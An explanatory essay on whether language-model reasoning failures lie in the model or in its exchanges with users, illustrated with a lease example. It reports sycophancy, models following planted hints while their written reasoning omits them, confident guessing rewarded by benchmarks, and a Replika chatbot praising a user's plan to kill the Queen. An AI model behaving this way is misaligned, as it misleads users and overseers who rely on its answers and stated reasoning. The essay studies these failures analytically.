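# Do AI reasoning failures come from inside the system or from its interaction with people?

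## What makes a reasoning failure internal or interactive?

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about contracts, symptoms, code and tax. Sometimes they come away with a false belief or make a bad decision. The model may have given a wrong answer to a fair question. The person may have left something out, pushed the model towards a conclusion, or misunderstood a good answer. Researchers disagree about how often each happens, and the frequencies affect whether to focus on retraining models or on changing how people use them.

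An internal failure is an error the model makes even when it has everything it needs and no user influences it. An interaction failure is a wrong outcome that depends on how a person and a model exchange information or respond to each other. Telling them apart requires knowing something about how a model produces an answer.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, then adds one of the likely ones and repeats. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts a huge body of existing writing well. Nothing in this process tests whether a sentence is true unless the product adds a search tool or some other check.

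That is why an answer can read well and be false. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or unsupported by its sources. In *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 4 where to find the endangered Atlas Sheep, an animal that does not exist. It replied that about 10,000 of them lived in the mountains of Morocco and Algeria. The model made up the number, but the user's question introduced the sheep, so even this textbook hallucination came partly from the interaction.

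Many current models write a step-by-step chain of thought before the final answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model continues from, which often helps it with hard problems. The evidence is mixed on whether these steps show how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a hint to the question, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it in the chain of thought. Other studies in the same review found that models can keep writing steps long after settling on an answer, though the steps tend to be more faithful to the model's actual reasoning when the model needs them to solve the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. So if a user's remark swayed the answer, the chain of thought may not show it.

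Predicting text does not by itself make a helpful assistant, so developers add further training. One common method is training on human feedback, often called RLHF, which adjusts a model so that it produces answers people rate highly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two steps. People first compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one, and from these choices the developers fit a reward function, which gives any answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

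P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If answer A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time. The score reflects which answers raters preferred, and raters can prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. This is one suspected source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

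### A wrong answer and a wrong outcome

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". They distinguish three kinds: fundamental failures, which stem from a model's design and appear across many tasks; limitations in a particular field; and robustness problems, where the model does well until someone changes a detail of the question. The definition depends on the response itself, whether or not anyone believed it.

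Engineers who study dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a fault as the presumed cause of a problem. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver correct service. Many errors never become failures, because a backup catches them or the system never uses the faulty part.

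Their definitions depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a chatbot's boundary includes only the model, a wrong answer is already a failure. If it also includes the user, the same answer is an error inside a larger system, and it becomes a failure only if the user believes it or acts on it. Failure therefore means a wrong output under the first boundary and a wrong outcome under the second, and either can occur without the other.

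A wrong output leads to a wrong outcome mostly because the user trusts it. Calibration is how closely confidence, or trust, matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers an 80% chance of being right, 80% of them are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found them 88% confident on average and 79% correct. Most of the models were underconfident on easy science questions and reading passages. But when they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34% confidence when the true chance of being right was about 10%. The exact numbers may be different for newer models.

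Users also misjudge how reliable models are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people judged how likely a model's answers were to be correct after seeing its ordinary explanations. Their confidence tracked accuracy much less well than the model's own confidence did, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by trusting the model too much. The model contained some useful information about its reliability that did not reach users, so it is hard to attribute the failure purely to either.

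Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does, because someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or failing to use an answer that is right. Overreliance can result from automation bias, the human tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people usually overrely without intending to hand over responsibility.

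According to *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), overreliance requires both that the system produce an incorrect response and that the user fail to detect it. Underreliance has more to do with how people see their own expertise. The consequences also differ, at least in that study's setting. A community health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who accepts an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose.

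### One contract, five mistakes

Suppose a café owner leases an espresso machine for two years. Clause 9 of the lease allows either side to cancel on thirty days' notice. Clause 14, several pages later, suspends that right for the first twelve months. In month five, the owner asks a chatbot, "Can I cancel the lease?" The right answer is that the owner can't cancel until the first twelve months are over.

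In the simplest case, the owner pastes in the whole lease and asks a neutral question. The model picks up clause 9, misses clause 14 and answers yes. This is an internal failure, because the model had all the information it needed and nobody pressured it. After the model's reasoning has failed, the owner trusts the wrong answer and sends an invalid cancellation notice.

Now suppose the owner pastes only the page with clause 9. The model again answers yes, which is correct for that page. The problem lies in the exchange. The owner had the missing clause but did not know it mattered, and the model never received it, though it could have recognised its importance. The model deserves more blame if clause 9 opens with "subject to clause 14", because those words show that something is missing and a careful lawyer would have asked for the rest. Without those words, the model had less reason to suspect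 a missing clause, though it could still have warned that other clauses might apply.

The hardest case to classify is one where the model has the whole lease but the owner asks a loaded question. The owner writes that clause 9 obviously allows cancellation with thirty days' notice and asks the model to confirm it, and the model agrees. Asking the same model a neutral question shows whether this is a plain misreading. If it still misses clause 14, the owner's remark made no difference and the failure is internal. If it answers correctly, the wrong answer depended on the exchange and the failure is interactive, though the model still contributed to it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that an outside fault usually does harm only where the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the outside one in. Here the owner's mistaken belief is the outside fault and the model's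 sycophancy is the vulnerability.

A user can also misread a correct answer. Suppose the model replies that the owner may cancel on thirty days' notice once twelve months have passed, but the owner reads only as far as "thirty days' notice" and sends the letter too early. The owner made the mistake, but neither overreliance nor underreliance quite describes it. Overreliance requires a wrong answer, and underreliance usually means knowingly rejecting a right one, whereas the owner thought the letter followed the advice. One might still fault the model for putting the condition last.

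Finally, the model misses clause 14, but the owner checks the lease, finds the clause and rejects the answer. The model has failed internally and no harm follows. A test would record a failure if it scored the model's answer and a success if it scored the owner's decision. Both results are accurate, though the second is little help in predicting what will happen to the next customer, who may not check.

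Studies of reliance capture some of the five cases better than others. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions by who was right at first and whether the user then switched. An owner who correctly believed the lease was binding and kept that belief despite the model's wrong advice would show "correct self-reliance". Switching to the wrong advice would be overreliance. The other two categories cover users who start out wrong and either take or ignore correct advice. All four categories require the user and the AI to disagree at first, so they leave out an owner who starts out wrong and gets the same wrong answer from the model.

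### The two positions

On the internal view, reasoning failures are properties of the model that developers can find and train out. Song and colleagues trace many of them to the architecture, the training data, the objective of predicting the next word and even human feedback. The remedies they survey include better data, further training and new designs. Sensitivity to wording also counts as a defect in the model. If it answers two logically equivalent questions differently, it lacks robustness, no matter who typed them. Song and colleagues concede that biases that developers suppress in one context often come back in another.

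The interaction view treats the person and the model as a single system that reasons well or badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to a driver and a car, and conclude that AI "cannot be judged in isolation". They divide false output into drift in the model, illusion in the user, who mistakes fluency for reliability, and false confirmation, in which model and user reinforce each other's mistake. They support this scheme mainly with conceptual argument and three case studies, which show that such failures can happen but give little evidence of how often. They also attribute part of the problem to the model itself, and the companion paper, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues' *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026), proposes a mechanism inside the model to detect unstable reasoning.

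### Cause, location and remedy

Arguments between these positions easily shift between three claims: that the model caused the bad outcome, that the defect is in the model, and that changing the model would prevent the next case. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The owner who pasted in a single page caused the omission, but developers could prevent many such cases by training a model to ask for the rest of any contract before answering. That fix would not show that the model caused the problem. A defect in the model caused the plain misreading of the full lease, but a fix might come from the scaffolding, which is everything built around a model in a product, such as its prompts, search tools and interface. The product could run a second pass over the lease to look for clauses that limit the first answer. Fewer café owners would then send invalid notices, even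 though the model would be as prone to misreading as before.

The three claims differ most in cases of sycophancy. The tendency is in the model, but its causes may include the people who rated answers during training, and the failure itself also required an owner with a mistaken belief. Developers could retrain the model, the interface could restate the question neutrally before passing it on, or the owner could ask without suggesting an answer. If retraining works, the model is one good place to intervene, but the owner's wording may still have contributed to the failure.

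Cause is usually the hardest of the three to establish afterwards. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* points out that the logs of a harmful exchange are often not enough to distinguish ordinary user confusion from overreliance that the interface encouraged, or from drift in the model when someone rephrases a question. In the lease example, a saved chat with one pasted page contains a sound reading of that page but no copy of clause 14. If the owner misread a correct answer, the log doesn't record the misreading.

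## Why does alignment research look inside the model?

An experiment can show whether the model itself caused a mistake, which is often unclear from a saved chat. Researchers write a question that contains everything needed to answer it, give it to a model with no other conversation, and compare the reply with a known answer. A wrong answer can't be the result of a user misleading the model or leaving something out.

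Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, count the errors, and sometimes trace them to the model's training or to the computation behind an answer. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, also starts with the model for a practical reason: one model may serve millions of people, so correcting a defect in it helps all of them at once, including those who ask bad questions.

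### Which failures have lasted?

Song and colleagues draw the examples in their three classes (fundamental failures, limitations in a particular field, and robustness problems) mostly from tests of models from 2023 to 2025, and some, such as letter counting, are out of date. Models receive words in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

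Sensitivity to the order of multiple-choice options is another old weakness. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by giving them example questions whose right answer was always B, followed by a medical exam question with a different right answer. The models wrongly chose B at most 2% of the time.

More recent tests show other failures, such as inventing obscure facts. This fits the definition of a fundamental failure because it stems from how developers train all these models and appears in every subject. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions. The models' scores imply that they gave wrong answers to between 28% and 47% of the questions, when they could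 have declined to answer.

Models can be confidently wrong in games with hidden information. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model stated what it took the hidden state to be, separately from choosing its move. When it made a capture with high stated confidence, it was right in 1 case out of 62. Four other set-ups, some using a second lab's models, showed a weaker form of the same problem. A model can still win such a game, so a test that recorded only wins and losses would miss the problem.

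The robustness example is less clearly internal. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each medical question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 followed it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. The medical facts had not changed, so this counts as a robustness failure in the survey's sense. But the hint is also an outside suggestion, and a worried patient might type something similar. The failure could therefore also be classed as a problem of interaction, and it closely resembles sycophancy.

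All the models named in the factual and medical tests date from 2025, and their successors may do better. The case for the internal view should therefore rest on an explanation of why errors occur at all, because a list of mistakes goes out of date.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom did the work at OpenAI, give the best-developed explanation. It has one part for each stage of training.

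Even if the text a model learns to predict in the first stage of training contained no errors, the model could still get some facts wrong. Spelling follows patterns, so the model can learn it from examples and apply it to new words. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model that has not seen the date often enough can only produce something that looks like a date.

The proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting. Mix true statements with randomly chosen false ones, half and half, and have a program label each as valid or not. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The theorem says that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

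share of output that is wrong ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model and the training text each give to the statements above the threshold, and training the model to predict text pushes it towards zero. The middle term is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. If the model sorts statements no better than chance, it mislabels half of them, and the right-hand side comes close to 100%.

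An idea of Alan Turing's helps estimate how many facts are that hopeless. If you sample from a large collection, the share of your sample that appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, which lower the 20% to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong.

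The theorem treats facts as random and unrelated to one another, which few real facts are. It also can't explain why models have so often invented books and articles, since most publications turn up in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute those inventions to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, from 2024, has no standard of truth beyond the training text. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones.

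More importantly, the theorem covers only models that have had just the first stage of training. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers, does sums and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can decline to answer. Developers can teach them to do this in the second stage.

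The second part of the argument explains why that teaching falls short. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded this way. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to favour the versions that guess.

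Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner picks. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats "I don't know" when its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence p is above the examiner's threshold t.

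If t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, and the 2026 version has the correct figure.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. At 80% it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 75%, answering and declining have the same average score. Under ordinary grading, the 60% guess would average 0.6 points.

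Kalai and colleagues also tested how an attempt to reduce hallucination scores under ordinary grading. They had each model answer every question twice, then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and if not, the model declined to answer. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
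|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Most people would prefer Gemini with the check because it made about a third as many errors, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would score it ten points lower.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide whether to risk a guess. When the researchers did this, the models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

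That last result is evidence against a simple reading of the theory. If the models guessed only because the scoring rewarded it, stating new rules should have fixed most of the problem. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix, but not that they caused the guessing. Showing that would require training the same model under both scoring rules. Still, the argument is a good example of an internal failure with a human cause, since the defect is in the model and no user is involved, but people chose the tests.

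### The same mistake every time, or a different one?

A fixed question has another advantage, which is that researchers can repeat it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use repetition to split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the model gets the whole lease from the café example ten times, with a neutral question, and we score each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If it misses clause 14 every time, the average error is 1, and all of it is bias. If it misses the clause three times out of ten, the average error is 0.3. The average score is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of the right answer, so bias² is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The other 0.21 is variance, which makes up 70% of the error. The researchers call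 this share error-incoherence.

They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 models, generally running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic measure of error, but the squared measure gave similar results.

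In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer. Part of the reason might be that hard questions take longer, so the researchers also split runs of the same question at the median length and compared them. The longer runs were again much less consistent, though about as accurate on average. But when the researchers told the models to reason for longer, the errors mostly became slightly more consistent, so length itself is probably not the cause. A run that happens to be long may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone astray, though the study did not test for a mechanism.

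Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed flat or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts.

These numbers bear on an old worry in alignment research, that a very capable AI will steadily pursue a goal its developers never intended. Such a system would keep going wrong in the same direction, so its errors would be mostly bias. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

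The evidence for that forecast is weaker than the evidence for the measurements. Variance is only part of the error, and the consistent remainder, even if small, could still be the dangerous part. The tasks had known right answers, and the researchers think the training objectives suited them reasonably well. They say that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, bias could dominate as capability grows. The study weakens the assumption that a failing model must have a stable wrong goal, but it does not rule such goals out.

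Variation between runs also makes it harder to tell internal failures from interaction failures. If a model misses clause 14 in three runs out of ten, then one wrong answer to a loaded question and one right answer to a neutral question may be due to chance alone.

### Does the written reasoning show the computation?

If errors arise inside the model, the chain of thought is the obvious place to look for them. Researchers have several ways to check whether that text is related to the answer. They can delete or alter a step, or stop the model partway and make it answer immediately. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while processing text to predict something, such as the answer the model will eventually give.

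Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes and early stopping on two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial text and judge whether it had reached an answer. On a test that relies mostly on recalled knowledge, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it, while the models went on writing as though they were still working it out.

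On hard science questions, by contrast, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved at about the same rate as the reader of the text. The gap between the two rates was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the recall test. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern less clearly, with a gap of 0.227 on the science questions and 0.435 on the recall test.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model settles on its answer. They cut off the reasoning of three smaller models after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. They kept only cases where reasoning had made a real difference. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Gemma 4 often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS 20B took 43% to 68%.

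To check this, they altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. The comparison slightly favours the later text, because the model could still draw on the intact earlier part when the later numbers were changed. Even so, the early steps plainly contributed something to the answer that the later ones did not.

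The two studies seem to disagree about doubt and backtracking in a model's reasoning. Scalena and colleagues found a lot of rechecking after the answer had settled, but it had almost no effect on the answer. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking almost entirely in responses where the probe also registered a large shift, and took it as a sign of real uncertainty. Both can be right, because backtracking may mark a question that is hard for the model without changing the answer, and Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether backtracking and the shifts happen at the same moment.

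Commercial models vary just as much. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports on 16 of them. In most general-purpose models, the reasoning steps had little effect on the answer. In o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, which suggests that the answers depended on the steps. On the sixth task, a set of medical exam questions, the figure was only 24%. Afolabi and colleagues used questions from the same source and got a similar result with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they blanked out one piece of the stated reasoning at a time, about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Recall helps on medical exams, so this may be the easy-question pattern again.

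A low figure like this is hard to interpret, since an answer can stay the same after one step is removed if the other steps carry the same information. The hints give firmer evidence, because the researchers also ran the questions without them and could see that the wrong hints changed answers. When a wrong hint changed the answer, Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did.

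The answers can still be right. GPT-5 got 92% of the medical questions right before anyone tampered with them. But the explanation is less useful as a check, because a doctor who finds the steps sound may be checking text that had little to do with the diagnosis.

### Uncertainty that stays inside

Researchers can use the same tools to look for doubt that a model's text leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Yet probes on the same models distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

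Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found something similar in five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Once the models had finished answering, the best probes cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and only 0.06 on mathematics, compared with the models' stated confidence. The probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, which is 0.5 for random guessing, rose by between 0.07 and 0.15.

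Kale could not run probes on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, because outsiders have no access to their internal numbers. The two models' stated confidence became more informative after they had worked through a problem. On mathematics, their average ranking score rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards. Only their developers could check whether these models, too, compute more about their own reliability than they state.

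There is reason to be cautious about claiming that these models can tell when they are wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares probes with simpler clues, such as the length of the answer, the probability of its words and the difficulty of the question. Early in the reasoning, the probes add little to these clues when comparing answers to different questions, so much of their apparent ability to detect errors comes from detecting hard questions. They can still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, so they also detect something other than difficulty.

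The other result comes from Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave small models chains of two to four sums and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. A probe could tell corrupted chains from clean ones almost perfectly, with ranking scores above 0.98 in all five set-ups, but it was almost useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, because it collapsed to two extreme values with similar error rates.

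A probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. This gives the internal view some support, because the failure lies between the computation and the text, where users can't reach it. It also limits what anyone can do with the signal. When Goel and colleagues used the signal to trigger corrections, two of their three methods made right answers wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones.

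### What a fixed question leaves out

These experiments can assign an error to the model because they keep the user out, but this also means they miss misunderstandings between the two. Kalai and colleagues give an example that their own theory cannot handle. Someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The answer may be true, and nothing in the question shows that the person meant landlines. Their definition of an error considers only the question and the answer, so it doesn't count the misunderstanding as an error.

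Stated penalties have a similar weakness. Someone looking up a drug dose needs far more certainty than someone looking up a singer's birthday, but hardly anyone says in the question how much they need, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that follows written penalties perfectly might still misjudge how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking.

Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the models' replies to 30 posts from an online medical forum, but the raters read finished replies to other people's questions. They could not add a symptom, ask what a word meant or argue, and they had no decision to make about their own health.

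Error rates on tests don't carry over to everyday use either. Gemini 3 Pro's 28% error rate on factual questions depends on which questions the test contains, and people ask different ones. Some people also look the answer up afterwards, while others misread a correct reply. Researchers can use a fixed question to measure how often a model misses clause 14 of the café owner's lease when it has the whole document. They would have to watch owners to find out how many paste in only one page or stop reading at "thirty days' notice".

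## Why do critics look at the model and user together?

Decades before chatbots, engineers found that automation in factories and aircraft cockpits could do its own job well and still create trouble for the person who had to supervise it. Critics who argue for studying a model and its user together draw on that experience and on a philosophical tradition that treats tools as part of how people think. Their recent claims differ considerably, and most have less evidence behind them than the findings from experiments on models alone.

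### Lessons from control rooms and cockpits

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating the routine work in industrial plants could add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. The operator usually remains responsible for abnormal conditions. Most of the job is then watching a machine that nearly always works, but the operator must suddenly take over when it fails. Bainbridge concluded, paradoxically, that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial.

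Some arithmetic shows how a similar irony could arise with chatbots. Suppose that a bad outcome requires a wrong answer and a user who accepts it:

P(bad outcome) = P(wrong answer) × P(user accepts it, given that it is wrong)

If a model gets 20% of questions wrong and users accept half of its wrong answers, they accept a wrong answer on 10% of questions. Suppose developers halve the model's error rate to 10%, and users, seeing fewer mistakes, check less and accept 90% of the wrong answers that remain. Users now accept a wrong answer on 9% of questions, hardly an improvement, although a test of the model alone would show that errors had halved. These numbers are invented, and only experiments on trust can show whether users relax that much.

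In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in pilots flying simulators. They distinguished between missing a problem because the automation didn't flag it and following the automation despite contradictory evidence. A café owner makes the first mistake by never looking for clause 14 because the chatbot didn't mention it, and the second by reading the clause but still sending the notice because the chatbot's answer was yes. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that weren't there, so asking people afterwards why they trusted a machine may not reveal much.

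The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system rather than of its individual parts. An accident can happen even when every part works as its designers specified. The owner who pasted in a single page of the lease is a small example, since the model read that page correctly.

Human factors research also suggests that trying to fix users instead of models can backfire. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) follow Bainbridge in defining an irony as a solution that makes a problem bigger. They apply the term to their own field, which relies mainly on training, procedures, design and automation. A warning attached to every chatbot answer could easily become another irony if people learned to ignore it.

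### What the model can't see

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) applies similar reasoning to language models. One of its examples is a phishing email, which might tell someone that a project deadline is close and that they need to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary work email, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. Developers could therefore prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail.

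They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They first included intimate images made without consent, then changed their minds because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. But they still think it's worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, since users would lose much less than if all emails were blocked.

That concession brings them close to their critic Cullen O'Keefe. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. O'Keefe's claim is about remedies, while Narayanan and Kapoor's title is about where safety is located. Both can be right, since whether an email is dangerous may depend on its attachment, and a change to the model may still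 be worth making. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that aligning models is not useless.

Their essay also supports the interaction view less than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and it excludes overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice. For those harms, Narayanan and Kapoor write, "studying models makes sense". The two problems differ because a fraudster has reason to hide what an email is for, while the café owner wants a correct answer and would paste in the rest of the lease if asked.

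In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler gives the example of a user who wants help recovering a huge inheritance that the user says their mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to the mother, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. Osler points out that Claude doesn't know who the mother is and has no way to check. Many personal stories also depend on interpretation, such as accounts of who behaved badly in a break-up. Osler accepts that developers could build in fact-checking and reduce sycophancy, but expects models to go on relying on people's own accounts of their lives.

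The inheritance example is a better argument for the interaction view than the phishing example, because it concerns honest users and facts that no training data contains. But a model need not treat every story as true. Developers could train it to say that its advice depends on the inheritance being real and to ask how the user knows about the vault.

### Where is Otto's memory?

Osler's main argument, about where thinking takes place, builds on a 1998 thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In it, Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art in New York is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what Inga's memory does for her. Theories of distributed cognition develop this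 idea that thinking can extend across people and their tools.

Osler treats this as a matter of degree. A tool is more closely integrated with someone's thinking if they can reach it easily, use it often, trust it and have tailored it to themselves. Otto's notebook is highly integrated, while a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days is less so. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could be as closely integrated as the notebook.

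Osler then imagines Otto using such a chatbot instead. Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, and its list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. He goes looking for the museum, thinking he remembers it. If the chatbot also generated a picture of him inside the museum, he might come to remember a visit. On Osler's account, the false memory belongs to the combined process of Otto and the chatbot, just as his accurate memories do. Osler therefore describes Otto as hallucinating with the AI, with the chatbot's false answer being only part of how that happens.

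This explains why a false answer can do more damage to someone who relies on a chatbot every day than to someone who consults it once. It doesn't show that the mistake lies outside the chatbot. Osler says that in this example the AI introduces the error, and only the resulting hallucination belongs to the joint process. If a stranger wrote a wrong address in Otto's notebook, the notebook could still be part of his memory, but the obvious remedy would be to correct the entry.

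The theory is more useful when the false belief comes from the user. Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with "Sarai", a Replika companion chatbot. He told it he was a Sith assassin, a kind of Star Wars villain, and it replied that it was impressed. It also called his plan wise and said he was well trained.

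Osler argues that Chail used Sarai both as a tool for recording and working out his plans and as a companion whose approval made a private belief feel shared. A notebook can serve only the first purpose. People check their sense of reality against other people's reactions, and a friend would probably have been alarmed.

A single case can't show whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot. An assessment after his arrest found that he was suffering from psychosis, with delusions and auditory hallucinations. Because people with delusions often don't act on them, Osler suggests that Sarai's agreement helped turn belief into action, but calls this speculative. The delusion came from Chail, but the chatbot was also plainly defective, because it praised his assassination plan.

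### Three traps and a famous conversation

In *From Consumption to Reflection*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) try to explain in more detail how a person and a model go wrong together. They use the term "relational drift" for errors that grow because both have the same weaknesses, and they complain that safety researchers look almost exclusively at the machine. They draw partly on Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation as the work of a whole system of people and instruments.

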